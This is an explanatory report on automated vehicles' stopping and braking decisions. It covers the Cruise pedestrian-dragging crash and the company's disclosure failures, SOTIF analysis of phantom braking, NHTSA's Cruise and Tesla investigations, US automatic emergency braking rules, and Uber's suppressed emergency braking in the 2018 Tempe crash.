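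Koopman also suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise stalls may have encouraged the company to get its cars out of the way quickly. This is conjecture, but the recall filing states that Cruise designed the post-collision manoeuvre to minimize both safety risks and "other disruption". Tandon and colleagues seem to be describing the same crash when they write that a robotaxi's sudden stop left a pedestrian pinned under a tyre and caused more harm. However, Exponent's timeline shows that the dragging happened because the car moved again after stopping.

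Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car in the same situation would remain stationary. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car but not for a large fleet. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. At Cruise's estimated rate, that distance would produce about 0.6 to six such collisions.

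Moving to a better place requires reliable knowledge of what is around and under the car, which is hardest to get just after a collision. One crash can show this, but it cannot establish that staying put is generally safer.

### What Cruise told regulators

The dragging was an engineering failure. Cruise also failed to tell regulators about it, which Koopman considers arguably the main reason the company eventually had to shut down its operations.

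Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. Those officials included the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions, but poor internet connections probably prevented the two regulators from seeing it properly. In those meetings, nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the whole video that afternoon and discussed the dragging with the company. The clip journalists saw left out the dragging, as did Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA.

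Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to mislead them. The firm did not interview the regulators. It was also working for General Motors (GM), Cruise's majority owner, and Smith (2024) notes that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Prosecutors later went further, charging Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve the criminal charge through a deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

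The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, and the company paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned. The company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. GM (2024) cited the considerable time and resources the work would need, so the crash may not have been the only cause.

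### A worked comparison of stopping places

If a car has a choice of places to stop, the best one can depend on whether delay is taken into account. In an example with invented numbers, a robotaxi with one passenger is on a busy 25 mph street when the sensor covering its right side degrades. It could stop in its lane at once, cross a cycle lane to reach a shoulder 100 metres ahead, or drive slowly for half a mile to a quiet side street.

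| Option | Injuries to occupants per 10,000 stops | Injuries to following traffic and others nearby per 10,000 stops | Delay to other people per stop, in person-hours | Combined cost per stop, in person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Reach the shoulder | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Limp to the side street | 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 8.2 |

The two moves cause more injuries in this example because the car has to drive with a poor view of its right side, where the cyclists are. The lane stop's six person-hours of delay could come from 240 people each losing a minute and a half.

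The lane stop has the fewest injuries, with four per 10,000 stops, followed by the shoulder with five and the side street with eight. To include delay, suppose one injury is as bad as 10,000 lost person-hours. One injury per 10,000 stops is then as bad as one lost person-hour per stop, so the figures in each row can be added. By this total, the shoulder is the best option and the lane is the worst.

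The result depends heavily on the exchange rate between injuries and delay. If an injury counts for more than 50,000 person-hours, the lane stop is best again. The result also depends on the time and place. At three in the morning, the lane stop might delay others by only 0.2 person-hours, for a total of 4.2, and would beat the shoulder even at the original rate. On a motorway, injuries to following traffic from a lane stop might rise from three to 30, and the lane stop could easily come last even without counting delay.

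Now suppose the car has just hit something, and there is a 1% chance that a person is underneath and moving would injure them further. Either move would then cause an average of 100 extra injuries per 10,000 stops. At the original exchange rate, that is equivalent to losing 100 person-hours per stop, while moving saves only five or six hours of delay. The car should therefore stay where it is until someone has checked underneath.

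### Refuge lanes and safe harbours

García and colleagues report that BSI ranks parking areas as the least risky places to stop, followed by laybys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, and bus or cycle lanes. A stop that completely blocks a traffic lane ranks as the most risky. Stopping in the lane can still cause the fewest injuries in the example above, because the example includes the danger of getting to each place. BSI's concept of a "minimal risk event" also accounts for this danger, combining the trigger, the manoeuvre and the final position so that developers can reduce the total risk.

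Road builders could also provide better places to stop. García and colleagues propose two designs for major roads:

- An emergency refuge lane runs alongside the road, beyond the hard shoulder, and has room for several vehicles. It resembles the emergency areas on England's smart motorways, which hold one vehicle each.
- A safe harbour is a parking area away from the main carriageway, for example on unused land inside an interchange. It holds more vehicles and keeps them away from passing traffic.

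Cars in a refuge lane are still exposed to traffic. A safe harbour protects them better but is harder to reach, and a car with a failing sensor might have to drive some distance to get there. García and colleagues expect a damaged car to approach a refuge lane along the hard shoulder at no more than 30 km/h (about 19 mph). To work out how much room it would need, they had human drivers in three ordinary cars pull in ahead of a parked vehicle, ten times at each of three speeds. These trials can help engineers set the dimensions of a refuge lane, but they do not test whether an ADS with a damaged sensor could park in one.

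## Unnecessary braking as a safety hazard

A car can brake hard for a hazard that does not exist, even when every part works as designed. This is popularly called phantom braking. The driver behind sees a clear road and has no reason to expect a stop. The fallback rules do not help, because the automated driving system has not detected a failure that would trigger them.

Engineers deal with this kind of problem under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Safety of the intended functionality, usually shortened to SOTIF, means the absence of unreasonable risk caused by shortcomings in a system's design or performance rather than by a breakdown. The standard applies to driver assistance as well as to full automation. It also has some legal weight. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023)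 notes that UN Regulation 157 requires safety assessors to be competent in ISO 21448, and that German rules accept compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

### Faults and insufficiencies

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a short circuit that makes a controller apply the brakes. Engineers use it to prevent or contain such departures from the car's specification. It is based on the assumption that the specified behaviour is itself safe, and ISO 21448 covers the cases where it isn't. For example, a radar may correctly register a strong reflection from a steel plate in the road, and the software may mistake the plate for a stopped car and brake. No part has failed, so replacing the radar with an identical one would not prevent the braking.

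ISO 21448 calls the underlying shortfall a functional insufficiency. It is a performance insufficiency if the technology cannot do what the task requires, such as when a camera cannot tell a shadow from a solid object, and an insufficiency of specification if the engineers' instructions were wrong or incomplete. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) puts the rule that a remotely driven car should simply brake when it loses its connection in the second group, because the rule ignores the vehicle behind.

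An insufficiency can go unnoticed for years until a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific feature of a scenario, such as low sun or a cyclist riding close behind. Developers therefore have to search for these conditions as well as for insufficiencies. *What is SOTIF*, a guide from the simulation software company Ansys, explains that the SOTIF standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

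| Area | Type of scenario | Example for emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A car ahead stops in daylight and the system brakes correctly |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | The system brakes at steel plates, and its developers know it |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | The system would brake at a certain shiny lorry, but nobody has tried it |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | The system would handle an unusual trailer well, but nobody has tried it |

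Developers try to shrink Area 2 (known hazardous scenarios) and Area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios). They can test whether the system behaves safely in known scenarios. For unknown ones, they can only argue that the chance of meeting a dangerous one is low enough, according to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the standards association ASAM. Phantom braking often starts in Area 3 and moves to Area 2 when customers complain.

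Putze and colleagues find the vocabulary of ISO 21448 (SOTIF) circular because it defines hazards, triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies in terms of "hazardous behaviour", which neither it nor ISO 26262 defines. They suggest defining the term as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. They also note that both standards limit harm to injury or damage to people's health. A false stop that delays a tram for ten minutes but hurts nobody therefore causes no harm, so SOTIF leaves out obstruction, as does the definition of a minimal risk condition.

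### Carrying a false stop through the analysis

ISO 21448 uses automatic emergency braking (AEB) as a worked example. AEB is a feature of human-driven cars that applies the brakes when a crash is imminent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the example step by step.

Braking with nothing in the way is hazardous because it can make passengers fall or lead a following vehicle to hit the car from behind. Under ISO 21448, developers may drop a hazard from the analysis if it cannot hurt anyone or if the people involved can generally control it. A rear-end collision meets neither condition, so it stays in the analysis. Putze and colleagues consider this step too crude because it reduces severity and controllability to yes-or-no questions, with no stated reason, whereas ISO 26262 grades both on scales.

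When an automated vehicle stops unnecessarily, the driver behind has to avoid the crash. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on SOTIF analysis, observes that other road users often have little ability to control a hazardous event. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard to a standstill, the rear driver avoids a crash only if the time gap between the cars is at least as long as that driver's reaction time. At 25 mph, a driver who follows one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react would need about 6 more metres to avoid hitting the car in front.

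The next step is to set an acceptance criterion, a limit on how much risk may remain. In the ISO example, the emergency braking system must not brake unintentionally more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Developers estimate how far human drivers travel per rear-end collision by dividing the total distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of these collisions. Using round, illustrative numbers, 3 trillion miles and 2 million collisions give one collision per 1.5 million miles.

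Developers can show that a system meets this limit by driving it −ln(*α*)/*A* miles without any unintended braking, where *A* is the acceptable rate per mile and *α* is the permitted chance of wrongly passing a bad system. For *α* = 5%, that is about three times the average distance between human collisions, or 4.5 million miles. The system fails if it brakes unintentionally even once, and a developer who has to modify it must start a new test from zero.

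This test treats every false stop as a crash, although most are harmless. ISO 21448 therefore also lets developers work backwards from harm to the braking behind it:

acceptable false stops per mile = acceptable crashes per mile ÷ (chance that someone is close behind × chance that they cannot avoid a crash × chance that the crash is severe enough to count)

Suppose another driver is close behind in one out of ten false stops, one in ten of those drivers cannot avoid a collision, and every collision counts. Then only one false stop in 100 leads to a crash, so the acceptable rate rises to one false stop per 15,000 miles and the required test distance falls to 45,000 miles.

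The assumptions about the following driver cut the test to a hundredth of its length. Putze and colleagues object that the ISO example treats such probabilities as known from field data, when they can depend on the system itself. A robotaxi in dense city traffic might have a driver close behind in half of its false stops, and the acceptable rate would then be one per 75,000 miles. They also point out that the example is optional guidance. The standard does not require developers to quantify risk.

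If the remaining risk is too high, the developers have to change the system. They could improve its sensors or software, or restrict it, for example by capping how hard it may brake when only one sensor indicates an obstacle. Unless the car is a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, they could also have the system hand authority back to the driver.

### False alarms and misses

Restricting the brakes reduces false stops but makes the car more likely to hit a real obstacle. This problem is large because real emergencies are rare.

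Suppose a car judges 10 harmless objects per mile, such as parked cars, shadows and plastic bags, and wrongly brakes for one in 10,000. It is right about these objects 99.99% of the time but still makes one false stop every 1,000 miles. If a true emergency arises once per 100,000 miles, false stops outnumber necessary ones 100 to 1. The car would also fail the more lenient ISO calculation above by a factor of 15.

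The developers can raise the car's detection threshold so that it needs stronger evidence before braking. The car will then mistake fewer shadows for obstacles, but it will also miss more pedestrians in dark clothing. The next table extends the example to 10 million miles with 100 true emergencies. The miss rates are also invented.

| Threshold | Harmless objects that trigger braking | Emergencies missed | False stops | Missed emergencies |
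|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 5 |
| High | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20% | 100 | 20 |

The best threshold depends on how much harm each type of error causes. If one false stop in 1,000 causes a rear-end crash and every missed emergency causes a crash, the medium threshold leads to the fewest crashes, with 6, compared with 11 for the low threshold and about 20 for the high one. But a missed emergency may mean hitting a pedestrian at speed, while many rear-end crashes only dent a bumper. If each missed emergency counts as ten rear-end crashes, the totals become 20 for the low threshold, 51 for the medium and about 200 for the high, and the low threshold is best despite its 10,000 false stops.

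Passengers and the drivers behind them experience false stops every week and may never see a necessary one, so their complaints push developers to raise the threshold for braking. Uber had suppressed emergency braking to avoid false alarms before one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

A better detector can reduce both unnecessary braking and failures to brake in time. Without one, most fixes for unnecessary braking make late or missed braking more likely. For instance, software that waits half a second to see whether an obstacle persists will avoid braking for many brief false detections, but at 40 mph the car travels 9 metres before it responds to a real obstacle.

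### The Cruise braking recall

NHTSA began investigating Cruise's braking on December 12, 2022, after receiving three reports of vehicles rear-ending Cruise cars that had braked hard. All three Cruise cars had a human safety driver on board.

NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), covers 7,632 hard-braking events. The agency concluded that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians and cyclists. That is roughly one crash for every 760 hard-braking events. NHTSA selected the events by measures such as deceleration, without assessing whether the car had a good reason to brake, so this is not the crash rate for unnecessary braking.

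NHTSA also investigated Cruise cars that had become immobilized. None of the immobilizations it reviewed led to a crash or an injury, so sudden braking did more physical damage in Cruise's record. The agency warned, however, that the danger of an immobilized car depends heavily on where it is and whether others can see it.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) describes a defect that could make the car brake when a vehicle or cyclist came up quickly from behind. The ADS could mispredict the follower's path, lose sensor precision because the follower was so close, or react wrongly to something unrelated ahead. In SOTIF terms, the close follower was part of the triggering condition, and the errors in perception and prediction were the functional insufficiencies. The hazard was that the car could brake just when the follower was too close to avoid hitting it.

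Cruise changed its software before the recall, partly in 2023 and partly while its fleet was off the road. It told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do, but the recall report contains no figures for this. NHTSA requested a recall in July 2024. Cruise (2024) disagreed with the agency's conclusion but filed the recall to end the matter. The filing covered all 1,194 cars in its US fleet, and NHTSA closed the investigation on August 20, 2024.

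### The Tesla phantom-braking investigation

NHTSA's Tesla investigation concerned driver-assistance features in the 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y, including Autopilot and adaptive cruise control, all of which need an attentive human driver. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) listed 354 complaints when the investigation opened on February 16, 2022.

NHTSA closed its investigation of unnecessary braking in Tesla cars on June 29, 2026, without a recall. By then the case covered 695,000 cars and 25,900 reported incidents, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2026). Typically, a car at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds although its lane was clear. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. Tesla changed its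 software in early 2022, and new reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

NHTSA identified no collisions. The drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. A simple calculation is consistent with the lack of collisions. If a car slows from 65 to 50 mph in two seconds, and a driver following one second (29 metres) behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard, the gap shrinks by only about 7 metres. If the first car instead braked hard to a standstill, the same driver would hit it.

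The agency called the demonstrated hazard to drivers low, but added that it was closing the case without ruling out a defect. The result is also little evidence of how hazardous false stops are in robotaxis, because passengers can't press the accelerator to cancel one, as a Tesla driver could within a second or two.

### False-activation tests in US law

A false stop can also come from AEB itself. A US rule adopted in May 2024, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, would make AEB compulsory on new cars and light trucks and set limits on both kinds of error. The text is in the federal government's online code, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. A car must avoid hitting test vehicles and pedestrian dummies in a range of situations. It must also pass two false-activation tests, both at 80 km/h (50 mph) in daylight:

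- The car drives over a steel plate of the kind that road crews use to cover trenches.
- The car drives between two stationary vehicles that stand 4.5 metres apart, one on each side of its path.

In both tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g to any braking by the driver. That limit is about a third of the deceleration in a typical hard stop, so a system that brakes gently by mistake would still pass.

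The tests cover two known triggering conditions, which places them in Area 2, and they cannot measure how often a car brakes falsely on ordinary roads. A system that makes one false stop per 1,000 miles could easily pass both tests. The test conditions also rule out some plausible triggers, such as passing under bridges or overhead signs and driving towards a low sun.

The compliance date is uncertain. In August 2026 the code still required most manufacturers to comply from September 1, 2029, with an extra year for small ones. NHTSA had made minor corrections in response to carmakers' petitions and rejected their other requests (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, sued in January 2025. According to Harris, Cheatum and Brown's *The Road Ahead for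 FMVSS 127* (2026), the court put the case on hold, and the Department of Transportation said in March 2026 that it was drafting a two-year extension. NHTSA's 2025 agenda also included changes to the tests, according to the law firm Sidley.

### Do cautious robotaxis cause rear-end crashes?

Critics often argue that robotaxis are so cautious that other drivers run into them. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022, according to an analysis cited by the California State Assembly, compared with about 32% of all US crashes in federal statistics. The two figures are not directly comparable, because operators of automated vehicles must report even light contact, while most statistics on human drivers include only crashes reported to the police. Test fleets also spend much of their time on city streets, where cars queue at traffic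 lights.

In rear-end collisions involving an automated car, the automated car is usually the one in front. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists 16 rear-end events, two of them simulated, and another vehicle hit the Waymo car in all but one. In eight of the real collisions, the Waymo car had stopped or was slowing gradually for a traffic signal or the traffic ahead.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared crashes involving driverless vehicles from several operators with a national sample of human-driver crashes from 2021 to 2024. To make the two sets more comparable, Jang looked at crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. In rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time another vehicle struck them (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). The human ratio was 1, as expected, because every two-car rear-end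 crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle.

The ratio of rear-end crashes in which a vehicle hits another car to those in which it is hit cannot show that caution causes crashes. Suppose that over some distance, human drivers hit 50 cars from behind and are hit from behind 50 times. A driverless fleet covering the same distance might hit 6 cars and also be hit 50 times. Its ratio is 0.12, compared with 1 for the humans, only because it hits fewer cars. Another fleet might hit 12 cars and be hit 100 times. Its ratio is also 0.12, but it is hit twice as often as the human drivers, and its braking might well be the reason.

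Jang recognizes that abrupt braking could distort the ratio, so checks how the vehicles were moving at impact. In rear-end crashes, 52% of the driverless vehicles were stationary, compared with 65% of the human-driven ones. Jang takes this to mean that the data show no such distortion. But a car that brakes without warning may well be hit while it is still slowing down, so a low share of stationary cars does not rule out abrupt braking.

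The difference is much larger in some other types of crash. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, 65% of the driverless vehicles were stationary, against 6% of the human-driven ones. Some of the stationary driverless vehicles may have paused unnecessarily in an awkward place. Others may have stopped because the ADS detected the other vehicle approaching, as a careful human would.

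For the same reason, a collision with a stopped robotaxi does not necessarily mean the robotaxi was at fault or too cautious. Caution plays no part when a robotaxi is hit while waiting at a red light, but if it stopped on an open road because of a shadow, its braking contributed to the crash even if the law blames the driver behind for following too closely. These cases are harder to tell apart because operators write the crash narratives. When Jang used a language model to read the narratives, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed the automated vehicle striking the other one. Jang therefore used the contact points for the ratio.

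The best evidence that braking causes some crashes is still NHTSA's investigation of Cruise, which examined individual cases. A comparison of overall crash rates, such as *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), cannot alone show whether robotaxis in general are hit from behind more often, because rear-end crashes can become more common while the total falls. Researchers would need to know how often drivers hit robotaxis from behind per mile, how often they hit human-driven cars from behind on the same roads, and whether the robotaxi had a reason to brake each time. California's new hard-braking reports may supply some of the missing data.

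## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and suppressed emergency braking

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group tried to reduce false stops by making its test cars wait before braking hard and limiting how hard they could brake. On March 18, 2018, one of those cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates the causes of accidents and does not assign blame.

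### The last six seconds

The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own developmental ADS. The NTSB considered the system intended to be Level 4, but an employee supervised it from the driver's seat during testing. Rafaela Vasquez was the operator that night.

At 9:58 pm, the ADS had been driving for 19 minutes and was in the right-hand lane of North Mill Avenue, close to the 45 mph speed limit. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the median on the car's left, at a place with no crosswalk. The ADS recorded the following sequence:

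| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar detects her; no predicted path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
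| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the ADS plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible; the ADS begins to suppress braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds; the ADS plans a gradual slowdown |
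| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | Vasquez takes the wheel, which disengages the ADS |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had lost some speed before the impact, mainly because the ADS was slowing for a right turn at the next junction.

The ADS detected Herzberg early enough but did not correctly predict her path. It normally predicted an object's path from the goal it assigned to that type of object and the object's previously tracked positions. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually had the goal of following the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the ADS treated it as stationary.

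Whenever its classification of Herzberg changed, the ADS discarded her tracked positions, which would have shown her moving steadily across the road. Without them, it repeatedly treated her as either a stationary object or a vehicle keeping to its own lane.

The ADS also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

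No sensor or system reported a failure during the trip. In SOTIF terms, the unstable classification was a performance insufficiency, and the missing goal was an insufficiency of specification. The hazard was foreseeable, since Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and the company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

### How action suppression worked

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, explains what Uber had designed the car to do in an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required either of two things:

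- deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g)
- a change in deceleration, known as jerk, of more than 5 metres per second cubed

When the ADS detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the ADS checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the second began.

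If the hazard remained after one second, the ADS calculated whether it could avoid the collision within the two limits. If it could, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If it couldn't, it sounded an alert and began slowing gradually. It did not brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

Under this design, if a stationary obstacle was too close for the car to stop within the limits, it would be even closer after the one-second pause. The car would therefore brake hard after the pause only if something had changed, for example because a pedestrian had stepped back. In the most urgent cases, the car did little and relied on an operator it had not yet warned.

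Uber told NTSB that it introduced action suppression because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. NTSB's earlier *Preliminary Report* gave Uber's reason as reducing "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

The concern had some basis. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. The NTSB does not report how many of those followed a needless stop.

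Commercial pressure may also have contributed. Streetsblog LA (2018) relayed reports that Uber had made its system less sensitive to unidentified objects, that unnecessary braking made rides uncomfortable, and that the company wanted to carry paying passengers in Arizona by the end of the year. The claim about sensitivity came from two anonymous sources, and the NTSB's explanation of the crash does not depend on it.

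### What the lost second cost

The speeds in the table allow a rough estimate of what action suppression changed. When the ADS recognized the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had started braking at once within Uber's two limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph, because the limit on jerk meant that it needed more than a second to reach full braking.

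With the higher jerk limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been 20 to 25 mph and the impact energy roughly a third of what it was. The slow build-up of braking therefore made the impact more severe, as did the one-second wait.

Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. If it had reached that braking force instantly, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, nearly all the distance it had left. Brakes take a moment to respond, so the car might still have hit her, but at low speed. At that point, the crash was clearly unavoidable only under the limits Uber had set.

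Before the suppression began, the ADS took 4.4 seconds from first detecting Herzberg to recognize that she was in its path. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 243 feet (74 metres) away and could have stopped with a deceleration of about 2.7 metres per second squared. That is well below Uber's definition of an emergency, so a correct prediction at that point would have avoided the crash without triggering action suppression.

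### The Volvo's own emergency braking

The XC90 came from the factory with City Safety, which combined a collision warning with automatic emergency braking and could detect pedestrians and cyclists. City Safety switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving.

Fortune (2019) reported that the car's automated braking had been disabled to reduce erratic behaviour, which could easily be taken to mean City Safety. In fact, Uber gave that reason for restricting its own system. Volvo and Uber gave NTSB two different reasons for turning off City Safety:

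- The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals.
- The brake module could not decide which command to follow if both systems told it to brake.

Volvo later simulated how City Safety would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even with no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

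City Safety would have begun braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's ADS recognized the emergency, so much of the difference in outcome came from what each system did next.

The simulation favoured Volvo's City Safety system because it assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. The system could also respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that when braking would have begun.

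Thatcham Research, a British organization, drove a standard XC90 at a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle, under conditions that replicated the crash. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that City Safety might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

### What Uber left to the operator

With City Safety off and its own braking restricted, Uber relied on the operator in emergencies. Operators had to watch the road and the ADS, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, and the second did the recording. It then switched to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

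Video from inside the car shows that Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

Her lawyers disputed part of this account. They said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on a second phone (Billeaud, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

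The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

Action suppression made sense only if somebody was watching the road, and Uber had evidence that its operators sometimes weren't. It rarely reviewed the video from its operator-facing cameras, yet it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

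### NTSB's conclusions

NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the driving environment and the ADS, because her personal phone visually distracted her throughout the trip. It named three contributing factors at Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture:

- inadequate safety risk assessment procedures
- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators
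- a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency

It also named as a factor that Herzberg, whose blood contained methamphetamine, was impaired and crossed outside a crosswalk. Another was the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

NTSB addressed action suppression and City Safety in its 19 separate findings, not in this statement. It found that a design that ruled out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risks of testing on public roads. It also found that Uber removed a layer of protection when it turned off the Volvo systems without replacing their full capabilities.

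The NTSB wrote that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", because false alarms are expected in a system under development. It objected to combining the one-second pause with the decision not to brake hard to soften an impact, in a car that had few other safeguards.

The crash shows that fear of needless braking can lead a developer to remove a safeguard, which is especially dangerous when the remaining safeguard is a person with little to do. This does not mean that Uber should have braked for every possible hazard. Any automated braking system needs a threshold, and the crash does not show that every threshold is negligent.

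### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that the company's internal audit recommended an independent system that would brake automatically when a collision was imminent. When Uber resumed testing on December 20, 2018, it had changed much of the design:

| Feature | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
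|---|---|---|
| Response to an emergency | One-second pause before any braking | No pause |
| Hard braking to reduce an unavoidable impact | No | Yes |
| Limit on jerk | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| City Safety | Off in autonomous mode | On |
| Tracked positions after a change of classification | Discarded | Kept |
| Crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal | No | Yes |
| Staff in the car | One | Two |
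| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the two braking systems, which showed that the conflict that had kept City Safety off could be solved. It also installed cameras that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds, and created a separate safety department.

Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018 and reported that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians, because Uber already knew what had gone wrong in this case.

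Uber also reported that removing action suppression had not increased hard braking for false alarms. But Uber had made other changes at the same time and was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. At that speed, a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so it can wait longer for better evidence before it has to brake hard. Uber's experience therefore does not establish that a car could do without action suppression at higher speeds without making more false stops.

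### The legal outcome

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state eight days after the crash, and the company settled with Herzberg's family. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the decision on criminal charges to a neighbouring county. In a letter dated March 4, 2019, that county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Polk gave no reasons in the letter, but returned the case to the local office and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

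Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020. The legal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. This is a sound criticism of a design that gave its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, but a weaker objection to the charge, because the NTSB estimated that an operator watching the road would have had several seconds to respond.

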